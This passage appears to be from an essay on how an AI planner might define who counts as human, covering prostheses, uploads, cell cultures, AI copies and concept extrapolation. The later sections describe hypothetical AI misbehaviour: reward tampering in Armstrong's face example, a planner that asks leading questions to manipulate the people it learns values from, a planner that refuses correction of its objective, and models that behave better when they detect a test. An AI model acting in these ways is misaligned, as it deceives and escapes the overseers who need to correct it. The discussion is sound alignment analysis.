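A car that doesn't detect Adam and a planner that gives him $h=0$ both leave him out of the calculation, but for different reasons. The car's model of the road is wrong, and better training data might correct it. A planner with a strict tissue test could have completely accurate information about the woman with the artificial heart and still exclude her, and more data would only confirm that her heart is artificial. The two systems would also tend to exclude different people. The car might miss someone in a wheelchair, who would pass the tissue test, while the planner might exclude someone with an artificial heart valve, which the car's camera can't see.

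The analogy is therefore good evidence that designers can leave people out without meaning to and may not notice if they check only the average result. It provides little evidence about how a planner with a biological definition would behave, because the cars' mistakes didn't come from a definition.

### The cost of protecting too much

Excluding a person can be fatal, but protecting anything that might conceivably be a person can also kill people. When a pacemaker's battery runs down, a surgeon normally replaces the whole unit. If the planner counted the pacemaker as a person, throwing the old one away would count as killing, and the hospital might have to keep it charged indefinitely. Keeping one pacemaker charged takes little electricity, but if a planner had to ration power, a warehouse containing 10,000 of them could take priority over a hospital with 500 patients.

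Cell cultures are an even greater problem because they contain so many cells. A planner with a 1% credence that each cell counts as a person would value a flask of ten million cells as highly as 100,000 people. Suppose that discarding the flask would gain the laboratory 10 units, and that the planner counts the death of each cell that is a person as a loss of 1,000. The planner would then let a technician discard the flask only if its credence for each cell were below one in a billion. The planner protects the woman in the power cut because of its doubt, but if it applied the same doubt to every cell, it would halt medical research.

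A designer can compare the two errors. Let *c* be the chance that something is a person, *L* the net loss from wrongly excluding it and *C* the cost of wrongly protecting it. Protection is worthwhile when

$$cL>(1-c)\,C$$

For the power cut, *C* is 10 and *L* is 990 (the woman's loss of 1,000 minus the 10 units that the other residents gain), which again gives the 1% threshold. Suppose instead that a doctor must destroy a cell culture to save a patient. If the planner treats the whole culture as at most one person, *C* is 1,000, the value of the patient's life, and *L* is 0, because even if the culture is a person, destroying it ends one life and saves another. By this calculation, protecting the culture is never worthwhile, however likely it is to be a person.

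Over-inclusion also makes a planner easy to manipulate. If it gave weight to every flask of cells, a company could fill a building with cell cultures and claim most of the town's electricity. A designer can reduce this problem by applying generous protection only where it burdens others little. For instance, the designer could require a second opinion before anyone destroys an unusual organoid, without counting the organoid as a full person.

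If some devices or tissues turned out to be able to suffer, a planner could protect them without classifying them as human. Sauchelli similarly argues that AI systems might deserve moral recognition without being among "us", as some animals already do.

A planner can count the woman with the artificial heart as human without making the opposite error of counting a pacemaker in a warehouse or a flask of cells. She has human parents, lives as a whole organism and can tell the planner that she wants to live, none of which is true of the pacemaker or the cells.

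## Other criteria for who counts

The woman with the artificial heart wants to live, and most people would think that a better reason to spare her than anything in her DNA. Philosophers have proposed several criteria based on such facts, including what a being remembers and who cares about it. Cyborgs generally count under these criteria, because none depends on what a heart is made of. It is harder to say whether babies and machines do.

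### The same mind in a different body

In the seventeenth century, John Locke's *Of Identity and Diversity* distinguished a "man", a living body of a certain form, from a person, a thinking being that can consider itself as the same thinking thing at different times and places. Locke imagined the soul of a prince entering the body of a cobbler and bringing the prince's memories with it. The man would still be the cobbler, but Locke thought everyone would see that he was the same person as the prince, accountable only for what the prince had done.

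Philosophers now call the link between the prince's earlier and later life psychological continuity. Memories, intentions and character carry over from one day to the next, and these daily links can connect a person's life over decades. Suppose surgeons graft a woman's head onto a donor's healthy body. A friend who sees her face and talks with her afterwards wouldn't conclude, on then seeing the donor's body, that she had been talking to the donor.

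This criterion counts anyone with a prosthesis for as long as her mind continues, but it only connects an earlier person to a later one. To use it as a membership rule, a designer would have to start with a list of people and add whoever continues one of their minds. A newborn continues nobody's mind, so every child born after the designer drew up the list would fail. The descent test also needs a starting population, but it admits a baby through her parents. Locke's definition could admit a child once she can think of herself as herself, but she would have no protection until then.

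### Agency, theory of mind and self-awareness

Locke's definition of a person is a list of abilities. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, develops a more detailed list that an AI system would have to satisfy:

- agency, which means that it adapts its behaviour to pursue coherent goals in many different settings
- theory of mind, which means that it has beliefs about what others believe and can use them to communicate
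- self-awareness, which includes knowing facts about itself, recognising that they apply to it, learning about its own states by introspection, and evaluating and changing its own goals

Recognising that a fact applies to oneself is a separate ability from knowing the fact. Ward borrows an example from the philosopher John Perry, who notices that someone in a shop is leaving a trail of sugar and then realises that he is the one leaving it.

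These abilities are a large part of what people value in one another, and a being needs most of them to give a planner instructions or complain about the result. None of them requires a biological body. Ward regards all three as necessary for personhood but not clearly sufficient, and finds the evidence about language models inconclusive. Some models outperformed people on some theory-of-mind tasks, but small changes in wording could alter their results. Models answered questions about themselves better than chance but worse than people. Ward knew of no test of whether a model can reflect on its goals and change them. The survey covers models such as GPT-4, which newer systems have long surpassed, so its conclusions about machines are out of date even if its conditions for personhood are sound.

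Newborns meet none of the three conditions, and loosening the conditions enough to include them would also include many animals. *Will We Really Know Them When We See Them?*, an article on whether cyborgs and robots could be persons, asks whether a person has to be as self-conscious as a gorilla, a dolphin or a macaque, and finds no principled way to choose. It also asks whether people with degenerative brain diseases gradually cease to be persons. Otto, the man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on his notebook, would lose his standing as a person as his illness advanced, probably when he most needed protection.

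A supporter could also count abilities that someone once had or will have. The criterion would then no longer exclude Otto and most babies. It would still exclude people with severe, lifelong cognitive disabilities, and it might include every embryo.

### The wide human

*The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013) defines humans by their relation to a network rather than by a feature that each of them has. This planet-wide network, called the Wide Human, consists of biological people and their languages, cities, laws and machines. Anything that depends on the network to keep functioning and contributes to it to some degree is a wide human.

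He argues that technology helped make humans what they are. Early dairy farmers created conditions that favoured adults who could digest milk, and so unintentionally altered their descendants' bodies. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon proposes that early symbols had a similar effect on the brain, because people who learned them easily had an advantage. Even now, people can calculate with very large numbers only because they have learned numerals and routines such as long division. If people and their tools shaped each other from the start, it seems odd to treat a machine in someone's chest as evidence that she is not human.

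Roden defines descent just as broadly. A wide descendant is anything that results from a technically mediated process caused by part of the network or by an earlier wide descendant. This includes the girl grown from a synthesised genome, whom a strict descent test would exclude.

Roden accepts that toothbrushes, mobile phones and domesticated animals are also wide humans, so a planner who applied this rule would have to look after several billion phones. The rule also excludes some beings it should include. A hermit who lives off his own land and contributes nothing seems to fall outside the network, although he is still "narrowly" human, Roden's term for a member of *Homo sapiens*. A robot that people had to maintain would count, but it would stop counting once it could maintain and reproduce itself.

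These results don't refute Roden, because he is explaining what it would take to become posthuman, not deciding whom to protect. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024) uses "posthuman" for beings so enhanced that they are no longer unambiguously human by current standards. Roden uses it for something that has left the network through technical alteration, or for a wide descendant of such a thing. Leaving the network implies nothing about a being's inner nature, so it gives a planner no reason to stop caring about that being.

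### Standing that comes from relationships

On a relational account, a being's standing depends on its ties to others. *Will We Really Know Them When We See Them?* explores a version in which a person is an entity that appears to understand itself as a person and that other persons treat as one. On this view, persons become who they are through their relationships and the stories they and others tell about them. This would include someone whose whole body had gradually been replaced by technology, as well as Data, the android in *Star Trek*.

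In its favour, this is roughly how people behave. The article cites the philosopher Timothy Chappell, who argues that nobody checks a new acquaintance against a list of criteria. People assume that other humans are persons and look for signs of reason or feeling afterwards. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, add that nobody can verify the inner life of an artificial system, but people can observe how it relates to its users. They cite an experiment with 1,163 participants in which people were more willing to give an AI moral consideration if it had a body, helped others, made its own decisions or expressed emotion.

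That experiment measured what people respond to, and they could be wrong. Under slavery, many people's neighbours treated them as property. A planner that based *h* on existing relationships would have set it to zero for those people, and today would set it lowest for someone with no family or friends. The planner could also change the relationships. If it moved a troublesome man to a remote house and nobody visited him for a year, he might lose his standing.

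Pasandi and Pasandi also discuss Replika, an app that provides an artificial companion. They cite a study in which users' mental health deteriorated after the company changed the companion's personality. This is a good reason to count such a change as a harm to the users, but weak evidence that the companion itself could be harmed. A planner can record the distress in the users' terms of the sum, as it would record a dog owner's grief in the owner's term.

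### A concept with no required feature

*Will We Really Know Them When We See Them?* quotes the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, who regards *Homo sapiens* as a cluster concept, held together by family resemblance. Several combinations of features may each be enough to make someone human, and no feature has to appear in all of them.

One simple way to make this a rule is to count a being if it meets most of the other eight criteria, which are the four biological tests, psychological continuity, capacities, the wide human and relationships. A being then needs to meet at least five, so an amputee with heavy prosthetic legs can fail the tissue test and still pass easily.

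The threshold of five has no deeper justification, and the result depends on how the designer lists the features. For example, a newborn whom nobody wants meets the four biological tests and, on a generous reading, counts as a wide human, so she has the five features she needs. If the designer splits the capacities into agency, theory of mind and self-awareness, the list grows to ten features and the threshold rises to six. She still has five, so she now fails, although nothing about her has changed.

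Giving the features different weights would help, but somebody has to choose the weights. The same article points out that a person with a prosthetic arm is still human, even if the arm has twelve fingers and can bend steel beams, while someone with an entirely artificial brain is much harder to accept as human. Most people would agree, but they'd be relying on a judgement they had already made about what matters in a human being.

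### The case for being an animal

The best philosophical case for keeping a biological definition starts with the observation that people seem to be animals. Olson (2003), in *An Argument for Animalism*, defends the view that each of us is an organism. Animalists mean that a person is literally an animal, not a separate thing that has an animal body (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Suppose a woman is reading in a chair. Olson's argument has three premises. The first is that a human animal is in the chair. The second is that this animal is thinking, since it has a healthy brain and a good education. The third is that the woman is the only thing in the chair that is thinking. It follows that she is the animal.

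Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Few people would deny that human animals exist, and it is hard to explain why an animal with a working brain couldn't think. The remaining option is that a person and an animal are both sitting in the chair, thinking the same thoughts. The woman could then never know which one she was, because the animal would have the same reasons for believing itself to be the person.

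The main objection comes from a thought experiment in which surgeons move the woman's cerebrum, the part of the brain responsible for thought, into another head. The recipient remembers the woman's life and believes she is the woman. But the animal seems to have stayed behind, breathing and unconscious, with its lower brain intact. If the woman went with her cerebrum and the animal didn't, then she and the animal were never the same thing.

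Olson replies that in real life, having someone's memories and character is conclusive evidence of being that person, because the mind and the animal never separate. It is therefore natural to misjudge a case where they do. His reply explains how the intuition could be wrong but hardly shows that it is. One could defend a fingerprint theory of identity in the same way, since nearly everyone's fingerprints stay with the same mind and body.

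Parfit later proposed that a person is the part of the animal that thinks. On this view, an animal thinks by having a part that thinks, just as it digests by having a stomach that digests, so the animal is not a second thinker alongside the person. *On Parfit's View That We Are Not Human Beings* (2015) argues that the view creates its own metaphysical problems and contradicts every account of identity based on psychological continuity, including Parfit's own.

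Olson observes that relatives of someone in a persistent vegetative state don't usually think the organism in the bed is something other than the person they love. Some do seem to think so. The gravestone of Nancy Cruzan, an American whose brain injury left her in such a state, gives 1983 as the year she "departed" and 1990 as the year she was "at peace".

Animalism can count cyborgs as fully human. Olson holds that no animal is even partly inorganic, so an amputee with a new leg is a slightly smaller animal with something attached, and as much a human animal as before. The view has more trouble with where a person's boundaries lie, because it implies that a pacemaker or an artificial heart could never be part of her, however much she depended on it.

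Animalism also gives less support to a biological definition than it seems to. Olson claims that you and I are animals, but leaves open whether something that isn't an animal could be a person. He mentions gods and angels, and sees nothing in the idea of a person that rules out an inorganic one. If he is right, a planner can infer that every ordinary living human animal is one of us, but not that everything else is a mere thing.

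### Infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities

A species rule counts people as human regardless of their abilities. As *Will We Really Know Them When We See Them?* points out, a definition based on the genome makes athletes, chess grandmasters, newborn babies and people with severely impaired minds equally human.

Critics call this speciesism, meaning that it favours beings merely because of their species. A gorilla may be more self-aware than a newborn, so it isn't obvious why the newborn should have more protection. According to the same article, Chappell replies that including every human doesn't require excluding other species. People can include gorillas too if there is good reason to.

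That answer weakens the charge but doesn't explain why being human matters. A species rule also has a more practical defence when a planner is applying it. A capacity rule depends on estimates of the minds of people who can't speak for themselves, so a planner can more easily raise its score by reclassifying them. It would have much more trouble finding an excuse to conclude that they aren't members of *Homo sapiens*. The species rule also spares their families from having to prove anything.

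### The criteria compared

The table applies every criterion to the same nine cases. The genome test counts all differences and has a threshold of 3%, and the tissue test has a threshold of 90%. "Same mind" means psychological continuity with someone alive when the designer drew up the list. The amputee lost both legs at mid-thigh and wears two 4 kg prostheses. The newborn was born after the list was complete. The uploaded mind is an accurate computer emulation of someone on the list.

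| Case | Genome | Tissue | Descent | Organism | Same mind | Capacities | Wide human | Relationships | Cluster (at least 5 of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker user | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes (8) |
| Double amputee | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes (7) |
| BCI user | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes (8) |
| Gene-edited child | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | ? | yes | yes | yes (7–8) |
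| Newborn | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | ? | yes (5–6) |
| HeLa culture | no | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no (2) |
| Brain organoid | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no (3) |
| Uploaded mind | no | no | ? | no | yes | yes | yes | ? | ? (3–5) |
| Conversational AI | no | no | no | no | no | ? | yes | ? | no (1–3) |

The gene-edited child is KJ Muldoon, whose doctors corrected a single base in his liver cells. The edit doesn't affect any of his results. His capacities are uncertain only because he is a toddler, and children usually begin to pass standard tests of theory of mind at about four.

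The newborn has relationships only if someone has welcomed her. If a designer also required her to understand herself as a person, she would fail. HeLa cells fail the descent test as long as "parents" means a mother and a father. But they came by cell division from a woman with human parents, so a carelessly worded test would include them. They are also wide humans, since they depend on laboratories and contribute to research.

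Many people already treat a conversational AI as a friend and others do not, so whether it counts under the relational account depends on the user. It easily meets the definition of a wide human, because people build, power and use it.

Of the single criteria in the table, only the organism test and the descent test classify the first seven cases correctly. This counts considerably in favour of biology, and the cluster rule does equally well only because half its features are biological. However, the organism test also excludes the upload, for reasons unrelated to whether it can think or suffer.

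### Uploaded minds and their votes

Nobody can upload a mind, but Practical Ethics' *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* describes three ways that C, a patient with an untreatable illness, might try. Technicians could slice and scan his brain after death and build an electronic copy, or surgeons could replace his neurons one at a time. In the third method, proposed by the Japanese neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe, surgeons would separate the two halves of C's brain and connect each to an empty artificial hemisphere. If consciousness spread across the connection, as it normally does between the halves of a brain, technicians could later join the artificial hemispheres into a complete digital mind.

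If C is an organism, he dies of his illness and the digital mind is something else. If he is a mind, the answer is less clear, because the procedure can leave three conscious beings: the two separated halves of his brain and the digital mind. They can't all be identical to C, since one could die while the others lived. Locke opens the chapter on identity in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* with the same principle, that a thing in one place is never identical to a thing elsewhere at that moment, however alike they are.

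Practical Ethics suggests asking whether what matters to C survives, rather than whether C survives. Parfit likewise holds, in *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, that identity isn't what matters. That may comfort C, but a planner still has to count the results.

Roger Dearnaley, in *3. Uploading*, proposes counting the original biological individual. If uploading destroys a woman's brain, her upload inherits her vote, rights and moral worth. If the upload copies itself, all the copies share one vote and one unit of moral worth. Dearnaley argues that uploads would have human desires and would resent being slaves or second-class citizens, so a society that allows uploading has to give them rights.

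Dearnaley's rule splits one vote among all of a person's copies. Without some such rule, a person could outvote everyone else by copying himself. In a town of 1,000 voters, the only person who wanted to close the library could upload himself, run 1,000 copies and win by 1,000 votes to 999. Under Dearnaley's rule, each copy would have a thousandth of a vote, and he would lose by 999 to 1.

Splitting one person's moral worth among copies has worse effects. Suppose someone steals a scan of the woman with the artificial heart and runs 999 copies of her. If she and the copies split her moral worth equally, each has $h=0.001$. A planner would count her death as a loss of 1 unit instead of 1,000, and would cut the power to her street to gain 10 units. Dearnaley leaves open how to divide a person's share, so a designer could let the biological original keep all of it, but then the planner would count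 no loss from hurting the copies.

A better approach is to divide one vote among the copies but give each copy full protection. A vote is a share in a joint decision, and dividing it keeps other people's shares the same. But if a copy can suffer, the existence of 999 others doesn't reduce its suffering.

One reader of *3. Uploading* doubted that fairness requires one vote each, since powerless people have often been the majority and no country lets every human vote. Dearnaley answered that advanced technology makes sabotage easier, so a society can't safely have even a few very disaffected people with the skills to do massive damage. The reader replied that somebody could switch off troublesome uploads or copy them less often. This seems a strong objection to basing rights on the power to cause trouble, because an upload that nobody fears would need rights at least as much as one that everybody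 fears.

### Persons by default

When nobody knows whether something is a person, a planner could assume that it is, because treating a person as a thing can lead to slavery or death, while the opposite mistake often wastes only a little effort. Pasandi and Pasandi mention two arguments for leaning this way about AI. The philosopher Jeff Sebo argues for a wider moral circle as a precaution when uncertainty is high, and Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that AI systems may already deserve consideration because of the consequences of being wrong.

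As with the flasks of cells, the effort adds up when there are many such things. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a conversational AI, and a planner gives each a 1% chance of being a person. Together they have the expected weight of 10,000 people, more than many towns. But the copies run the same program, so probably either all of them are persons or none is. If the planner put them ahead of a town, there would then be a 99% chance that the planner had favored software that feels nothing.

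Copies are even easier to multiply than cells. Nobody can multiply patients with artificial hearts, so applying the presumption to them has few drawbacks and is hard to abuse.

Making all copies of a model share one weight would stop a company from gaining influence by adding more, but it would be terrible if the copies turned out to be a million people. Ward asks whether copies would be one person or many, and whether slightly retraining one would make it a different person, and finds no clear answer.

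A designer can limit the damage by protecting doubtful cases from cruelty without giving them votes or shares of scarce resources. The company could also have to provide for any copies it starts, much as parents must provide for their children, which might discourage it from starting a million.

### Being human and mattering morally

Being human and mattering morally are different properties. A HeLa culture consists of living human cells, but discarding it harms nobody, and kicking a dog is wrong even though a dog isn't human. A human being's moral status can also change during their life. Parfit treats "person" as a stage, like "child", that a human being may enter and leave, and he attaches most of a person's special moral status to that stage.

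In the planner's sum, the factor $h(i)$ determines whose gains and losses count. Being human is only a stand-in here for having a life that can go better or worse. Designers don't know which beings have such lives. If they did, they could replace $h(i)$ with a moral weight $m(i)$ and stop asking who is human. A planner that relied on $m(i)$ alone would need a theory of consciousness, and a newborn's safety would depend on whether that theory was right.

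The designer can reduce that risk by making human biology sufficient but not necessary for protection. Every living human organism counts, whatever its abilities, and anyone who has counted keeps that status for life. Other beings can qualify if there is evidence that they have interests of their own. This rule protects amputees and newborns immediately, and an uploaded mind can qualify without being an organism. People would still disagree about whether embryos count and how much evidence a machine should have to provide.

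The planner needs a separate rule for whose orders to obey. Dearnaley warns that having human values is different from caring about other people's, and gives Stalin as an example. Stalin would have passed every biological test, and the planner should have protected him from injury without taking his orders. A newborn matters as much as anyone but can't give orders. When a man tells the planner through his brain-computer interface to keep his front door locked, it should obey because the door is his, and being just as human doesn't entitle his neighbour to have it opened.

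## How an AI could apply the concept of a human to new cases

All the criteria so far are written rules, and whoever writes a rule has to anticipate the cases it will cover. People mostly learn the word "human" without a rule. A child meets some people, hears what adults call them, and later applies the word to a man with a prosthetic leg without asking anyone. A planner could also learn the concept from examples and extend it to bodies the examples didn't include. But the same examples fit many concepts, which differ in which cyborgs they count as human.

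### Happy and sad faces

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before joining the company Aligned AI, calls this problem model splintering in AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Model splintering happens when features that always occurred together no longer do, and a goal based on them no longer has one clear meaning. Concept extrapolation is the attempt to extend the goal sensibly to such cases.

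In his example, an AI learns from images of faces. Every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has the word "sad". The AI gets its reward for "happy" images. At this stage it makes no difference whether the reward depends on the expression or the text, because they always match. Then the AI gains the ability to change the text. If the reward depends on the text, the AI can collect it by writing "happy" on a picture of a miserable man.

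Armstrong wants the AI to notice when the two features no longer occur together and to generate several possible candidates for the intended reward. One candidate rewards smiles and another rewards the word. Aligned AI published a benchmark that tests whether a system can produce such candidates. The AI needs more information to choose between them, such as an answer from a person.

Even listing the features a label could refer to is hard. Armstrong describes a task in which images of two handwritten zeros, one above the other, are labelled "zero", and images of two ones are labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But the upper left curve of one zero would sort the images just as well, as would hundreds of other details. His team found that unlabelled images can narrow the list. If the AI sees many images of a zero above a one, it learns that the top and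 bottom digits can differ and that it is worth asking which one the label refers to.

Sometimes a concept has only one plausible successor when it is applied to new cases, as when a car in a new colour still counts as a car. But according to Armstrong, the everyday idea of temperature has two: the quantity that physicists define from energy and entropy, and the feeling of being hot or cold. A doctor needs both concepts, because a patient with a fever can feel cold and shiver while the thermometer reads 39°C. "Human" may likewise need one successor for biologists and another for a planner that has to decide whom to protect.

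### Counting the rival concepts

Suppose a designer trains an AI planner on examples of ordinary adults, labelled "human", and of trees, furniture and shop-window dummies, labelled "not human". Every human in the examples has human DNA, a body of living human tissue, speech and human parents, and nothing else in the examples has any of these. The planner therefore can't learn from the examples which of the four features matters.

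A rule that uses only these four yes-or-no features has to give an answer for each of $2^4=16$ combinations. The examples settle two of them, all four features and none. The other 14 are open, so the number of rules that fit the examples perfectly is

$$2^{14}=16{,}384$$

Many of these rules are absurd. One counts a being with human DNA as human until it learns to speak. If the designer requires that gaining a human feature never makes a being stop counting as human, only 166 rules remain. The table shows how they classify some familiar cases, with a 90% threshold for living tissue.

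| Case | DNA | Tissue | Speech | Parents | Rules that count it as human, out of 166 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | yes | yes | yes | yes | 166 |
| Newborn | yes | yes | no | yes | 147 |
| Amputee with two heavy prosthetic legs | yes | no | yes | yes | 147 |
| Woman whose whole body surgeons have gradually replaced | no | no | yes | yes | 83 |
| Brain organoid | yes | yes | no | no | 83 |
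| Chatbot | no | no | yes | no | 19 |
| Shop-window dummy | no | no | no | no | 0 |

The most informative cases to ask about are those that divide the rules evenly. If people answer that the woman counts as human and the organoid doesn't, those two answers eliminate 130 rules and leave 36. A labelled example of a newborn would have eliminated only 19. The answer about the woman also settles the case of the amputee, who has all her features plus human DNA.

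These counts aren't probabilities. The woman and the organoid both get 83, but few people would find them equally doubtful, and the original examples don't explain why. The planner can use the counts to choose a question, but not to answer it.

The method also becomes unmanageable if the planner tries to list every rule. With six features instead of four, more than 7.8 million rules satisfy the same conditions. A planner would have to concentrate on features that actually occur without each other, as Armstrong's team did with the digits. Surgeons have been separating living tissue from human parentage for decades, so the planner should consider that case now. It can postpone the case of a being with human parents but no human DNA, because nobody yet knows how to make one.

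### Asking people, and acting before they answer

A planner that uses this procedure needs to ask only when the rival concepts of a human classify someone differently and the answer would change its plan. If it is choosing the colour of a hospital corridor, it doesn't have to know whether the woman with the replaced body is human.

When there is no time to ask, the AI can look for a plan that is acceptable under all the remaining concepts. Suppose the woman lives in a building that the planner wants to demolish. Waiting a week is acceptable under every concept, so the planner should wait. As in the power cut, a small chance that she counts as human outweighs a small gain. But delay can do harm. If a surgeon needs a decision tonight about which of two patients gets a liver, refusing to decide could kill both.

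The planner also has to decide whom to ask. If it consults only beings it already recognises as human, a planner with a strict tissue test will exclude an amputee when it asks whether that amputee is human. A designer can avoid this by choosing the first group of respondents in advance and including people with implants and prostheses. Their answers can then extend the concept.

The AI shouldn't control the wording of the question either. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that an agent's existing values can give it a reason to manipulate the process by which it learns new ones. A planner that would gain 10 units from a power cut might get the residents' permission by asking whether it may disconnect "a pump drawing mains power" without mentioning the woman attached to it.

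How well the planner resists the temptation to ask the residents a leading question depends on how it uses their answer. If it defines "human" as whatever people say is human, a leading question will get it the answer it wants. But if it treats their answer as evidence about a question it wants to get right, a leading question is useless, because it knows the residents would have said yes in any case. Armstrong argues that designers can fully solve the manipulation problem for agents that use probability distributions over possible goals, but warns that this approach may be too restrictive for agents in general.

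Concept extrapolation is not guaranteed to succeed. Armstrong told AXRP that he could easily construct toy examples in which it works and others in which it fails, usually because there are too many options and a wrong choice does too much harm. His favourite example of success is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The men who wrote the phrase didn't intend that result, but he thinks it follows fairly directly from the phrase. The connection is easier to see now that nearly everyone approves of women voting. At the time, opponents of votes for women could also claim to be following the original meaning.

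### Whether an AI would learn the concept anyway

This effort might be unnecessary if a capable AI would learn the human concept of a human without special training. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed, gives some reason to expect this. It holds that many different kinds of mind, trained or evolved in the same environment, will form roughly the same concepts. For example, trees share so many features that a concept of a tree would help any mind predict a forest.

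In 2023 Wentworth reasoned that if the hypothesis is right, neural networks probably contain concepts close to the things people want, and aiming a network at them should take little further training. He expected networks to contain such concepts, but he gave only about a 10% chance that developers would succeed just by rewarding good behaviour in the obvious ways and fixing problems as they appeared.

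Armstrong is optimistic for a related reason. Suppose an AI learns from videos of happy people. The goal that fits its training best is to fill the universe with such videos. A close second is to make actual people happy, because any good model of the world already contains the people in the videos. Making them happy fits the data far better than a goal about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If designers could rule out the first goal, they might be able to define humans and human happiness by giving examples. Armstrong says he strongly believes this but hasn't proven it.

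A critic of Wentworth's plan replied that some concepts depend on the kind of mind that has them. "Love", "humour" and probably "consciousness" may come naturally to humans and much less naturally to an AI. Other readers complained that the research tried to jump from a few very simple cases to a general theory of concepts. One compared searching for a formula for good concepts to searching for the formula for a strong economy.

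The concept "human" seems to be only partly natural. An AI that predicts hospitals, elections or traffic will surely find it useful to distinguish people from furniture and dogs. But the hypothesis relies on features that occur together, so it gives the least support when those features occur separately. An AI would naturally group an artificial heart with other pumps to predict how much electricity it uses, and group the heart's owner with other people to predict what she will say at breakfast. Neither prediction determines whether the planner should protect her.

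The best reply is that an AI needn't share our concept of a human if it can predict, in every case, whether people would call something human. One sceptic in an online discussion imagined an AI that models the world as quantum fields, the basic ingredients of modern particle physics, and never uses a category like "company" or "person". The other participant answered that the AI could still work out whether someone would call a given thing a company.

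A third participant objected that this works best while somebody is there to answer. Training rewards the AI for matching people's actual answers. When nobody is available, the AI has to guess what a person would have said, and its guesses may have matched real answers only in the situations that came up in training. Someone else replied that an AI good enough to predict a philosopher's next sentence has had a lot of practice at inferring opinions from its model, and that a person could always stay available to answer.

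The reply seems strong enough for most cyborgs, because plenty of people write about pacemakers and prosthetic legs, and their answers are easy to predict. It is weaker for the woman whose surgeons have replaced her whole body. People would disagree about her, and many have never considered the question, so there may be no settled answer to predict.

### Knowing the concept and being guided by it

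A planner can have the information that people regard the woman with the artificial heart as human and still keep her at $h=0$. It may also resist correction.

Suppose the planner's objective contains a strict tissue test, and its designer explains the mistake and offers to change the woman's value to 1. The planner evaluates this offer by its present objective, under which her death does not lower the score. If it accepts, it will leave the power on and lose the 10 units it would gain by cutting the power, so it has a reason to refuse.

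The result changes if the planner's objective is to protect whoever people mean by "human", with the tissue test as a first guess. The designer's explanation is then evidence that the guess was wrong, so the planner has a reason to take it into account. This is true even if the planner knows the same things about the world in both cases, because its objective now refers to what the rule was meant to describe instead of to the fixed rule itself.

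Nobody has a reliable way to install the second kind of objective in a neural network. Wentworth plans to learn to identify concepts inside an AI and then redirect its search towards a suitable one. One critic doubts that a mind stores its goal in a single place. The critic compares the plan to editing a man's brain so that he devotes his life to proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. After a century of neuroscience, a surgeon might get him to work on a mathematics problem for ten minutes, but then he would return to his habits, friendships and other interests.

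The comparison may exaggerate the difficulty, since developers can copy, inspect and retrain a neural network many times, which they can't do with a person. But it is a good reason not to assume that finding the concept of a human inside an AI would be most of the work.

### How to test a language model

Asking a current language model whether a woman with a pacemaker is human mainly tests whether it can repeat the usual answer. The moderation models that rated texts about disability as more toxic could have passed such a test if someone had added a correct definition to their output.

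A better test would be a planning task. In one set of trials, the model schedules power cuts for a street where a woman depends on an artificial heart. In the other set, she has her natural heart and depends on a ventilator, while the street, the benefits of the cuts and the danger to her stay the same. If the model cuts the power more often in the first set, the artificial heart has lowered the weight of her life in the model's decisions, regardless of how the model classifies her when asked.

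The tester needs many trials because such failures may be rare. If the model cuts the power 6 times in 100 for the woman with the artificial heart and twice in 100 for the other, the difference could easily be chance, but a difference of 60 to 20 in 1,000 trials each almost certainly isn't. The tester should also vary the wording, since the phrase "artificial heart" might trigger associations with equipment manuals, and disguise the scenarios in case the model behaves better when it detects a test.

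Uploaded minds and fully replaced bodies need a different measure because there is no agreed answer on whether they are human. A tester could ask people, including people with implants, the same questions as the model and compare the spread of answers. If people divide 60 to 40, a model that says "human" every time hasn't captured their disagreement. The model's plans would again matter more than its answers, and if it can't confidently classify an upload, it should at least pause before deleting it.

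### Implants that change what people want

Even if an AI planner recognises every cyborg as human, it still has to work out what is good for them, largely from what they want. Implants and gene editing can change what people want, and deep brain stimulation may already do so in some patients.

Roger Dearnaley, whose rule for dividing an upload's vote came up earlier, thinks this undermines value learning, the usual plan for aligning a very capable AI. Under this plan, the AI has a fixed goal of satisfying human values, whatever they turn out to be, and studies people to learn what they are. But human values come from genes and surroundings, and the AI can influence both. So it can change what its goal requires by changing people, without changing the goal itself. Dearnaley compares this to steering a car by a weathervane mounted on its bonnet.

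The table shows two plans for a town, scored by what the residents want now and by what they would want afterwards.

| Plan | Score by present wishes | Score by later wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Build better parks | 60 | 60 |
| Give everyone an implant that makes them delighted by a blank wall | 5 | 100 |

A planner that goes by later wishes chooses the implant. Everyone will be satisfied, and no one will complain.

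A planner that goes by people's present wishes avoids this, but it would also block changes that they have good reason to welcome. Suppose a depressed man wants only to be left alone. An implant relieves his depression and he starts wanting to see his friends. A planner that holds him to his earlier wishes would keep turning them away.

Dearnaley considers freezing everyone's values as they were just before superintelligence arrives. He objects that people then will have had almost no experience of the technologies they would be judging, and that freezing their values would also freeze their prejudices. Averaging values over a long period only slows the change in them. Another option is to ask what people would want if AI had never influenced them, but he doubts that anyone could work this out in a society full of AI.

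Upbringing and persuasion can change people only so far, but Dearnaley sees no such limit on what genes and implants can do. He expects that within about a century of the first superintelligence, engineers could turn a person into something close to a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical agent that wants only more paperclips. If they used a small brain implant, the person would still pass all four biological tests. A biological definition can therefore protect the right people without settling what that protection is for.

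Nobody has to intend this outcome. If each generation keeps 95% of the values of the one before, and the losses are never recovered, the share left after 50 generations is

$$0.95^{50}\approx 0.08$$

or about 8%, although no generation would have noticed a dramatic break. Dearnaley puts the chance of losing everything we now value in some such way at roughly 50%. This is a personal estimate and he doesn't derive it from anything.

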